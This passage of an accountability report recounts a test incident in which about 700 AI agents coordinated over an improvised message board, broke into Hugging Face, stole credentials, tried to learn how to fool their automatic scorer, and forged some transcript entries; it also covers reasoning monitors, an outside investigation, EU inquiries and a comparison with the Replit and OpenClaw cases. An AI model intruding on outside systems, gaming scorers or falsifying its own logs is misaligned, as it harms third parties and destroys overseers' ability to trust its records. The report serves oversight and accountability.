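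OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the intruder by comparing their records. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. It had also found the same outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. Each company had held part of the evidence for days. The match would have been much harder if OpenAI had not kept a copy of the agents' files, or if Hugging Face had not kept a list of the stolen credentials.

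OpenAI's records also contained warnings, but these had little effect because the people with the authority to stop the tests had not read them. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders already understood on 27 June that agents in the test were using an improvised message board. The leaders who dealt with the takeover on 5 July did not know about the board or see why it mattered.

OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

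OpenAI shut down the main model involved and restricted access to it. It now requires a model's reasoning to be monitored whenever a comparably capable model uses tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the decision of 27 June quite directly. But in August OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs, so its published account covers the agents' conduct in far more detail than the decisions of the people in charge of them.

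### An outside investigation

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

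OpenAI told the investigators that neither they nor its own researchers could query the main model, so it could not give an account of its actions afterwards. The investigators relied instead on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and on messages between agents. These accounts from during the act were very informative. Agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and probably unauthorised, but most of them joined in anyway and a few refused.

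The agents' reasoning also helped to establish their motive, which a list of actions could not have done. OpenAI says a main reason for the attack was that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The two explanations overlap, since OpenAI also describes agents that already had an answer and kept going because they worried about the scoring. But they suggest different precautions, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

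About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, because the agents had found ways to make a transcript show one action while they carried out another. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed better forgeries.

This is a serious problem for the view that accountability rests on records, because that view assumes the agent does not write its own log. Hashing or signing false entries would not help. A record that someone else keeps, out of the agent's reach, gives better protection. Hugging Face's list of the intruder's actions was such a record.

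The investigation had limits that affect how far outsiders can rely on it:

- OpenAI set the dates to be covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they point out in the text.
- They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.
- There was too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the investigators could not exclude the possibility that it had misled them.
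- The agreed questions left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of an incident into system factors such as training and design, the circumstances in which the agent worked, and errors in the agent's own observation, reasoning or actions. Wijk and colleagues examined the last two. On system factors, the public has only OpenAI's statement that attempts to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. METR wants outside experts to have more access, so that they can run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By the time of that article, METR had collected 44 cases of agents that defied their users' intentions,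 escaped from tests or faked results.

### The European inquiries

Everything OpenAI published in August was voluntary. The company decided which questions to answer, and nobody outside it could compel a better reply. The European Commission is the first public body known to be seeking answers about the incident under a law that lets it impose fines.

The inquiries also cover Anthropic, which disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July that the Commission was talking to both companies (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that these powers include the right to interview a company's staff.

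In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced that its AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on reporting by Euronews. The requests are the step from information to debate in Schillemans's phases of accountability.

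The Commission may still lack the authority to pass judgement. The AI Act exempts research, so *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questioned whether it covers models that escape from a test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company found at fault could pay up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

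The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither the requests nor the replies are public, so outsiders cannot yet compare what the companies told the regulator with what they said publicly. If the research exemption applies, a company would have to explain less to the Commission about an agent that breaks out of a test than about one it has released, even though the harm to the affected organisation is the same.

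### The cases compared

| Case | Account from the agent | Account from the log | Account from the organisation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | None | None from the airline; the customer had a screenshot | An employee admitted the error; the airline then denied liability | $812.02 to the customer |
| Replit | Admitted the deletion; wrong about restoring the data | No full log made public | The chief executive accepted fault within days | Refund offered; live databases separated |
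| OpenClaw | An attack, then an apology | Public posts showed what it did but not who ran it | None for more than a week | No legal remedy pursued |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Nobody could question the main model; its written reasoning survived | Detailed, with some false entries | Disclosure within two days of the alert on 19 July; full reports in August | Model shut down, new controls, European inquiry |

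In all four cases, some of the most useful evidence came from the person or company that was harmed. Moffatt had taken a screenshot, and Lemkin tested the agent's claim by trying to restore the data. Shambaugh could cite a public exchange about the code, and Hugging Face had its own record of the intrusion. With this evidence, each could challenge the account they received or do without one.

They were also unusually well placed to do so. Three of them had technical skills and a large audience, and Moffatt was persistent enough to pursue a few hundred dollars for more than a year. Incidents that harm people without these advantages probably go unreported more often, so these four cases may make getting an account look easier than it is. The recipient in the email case at least has the email, but Ms Okafor has no record of what the agent did and may not know that anything happened unless the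 company tells her.
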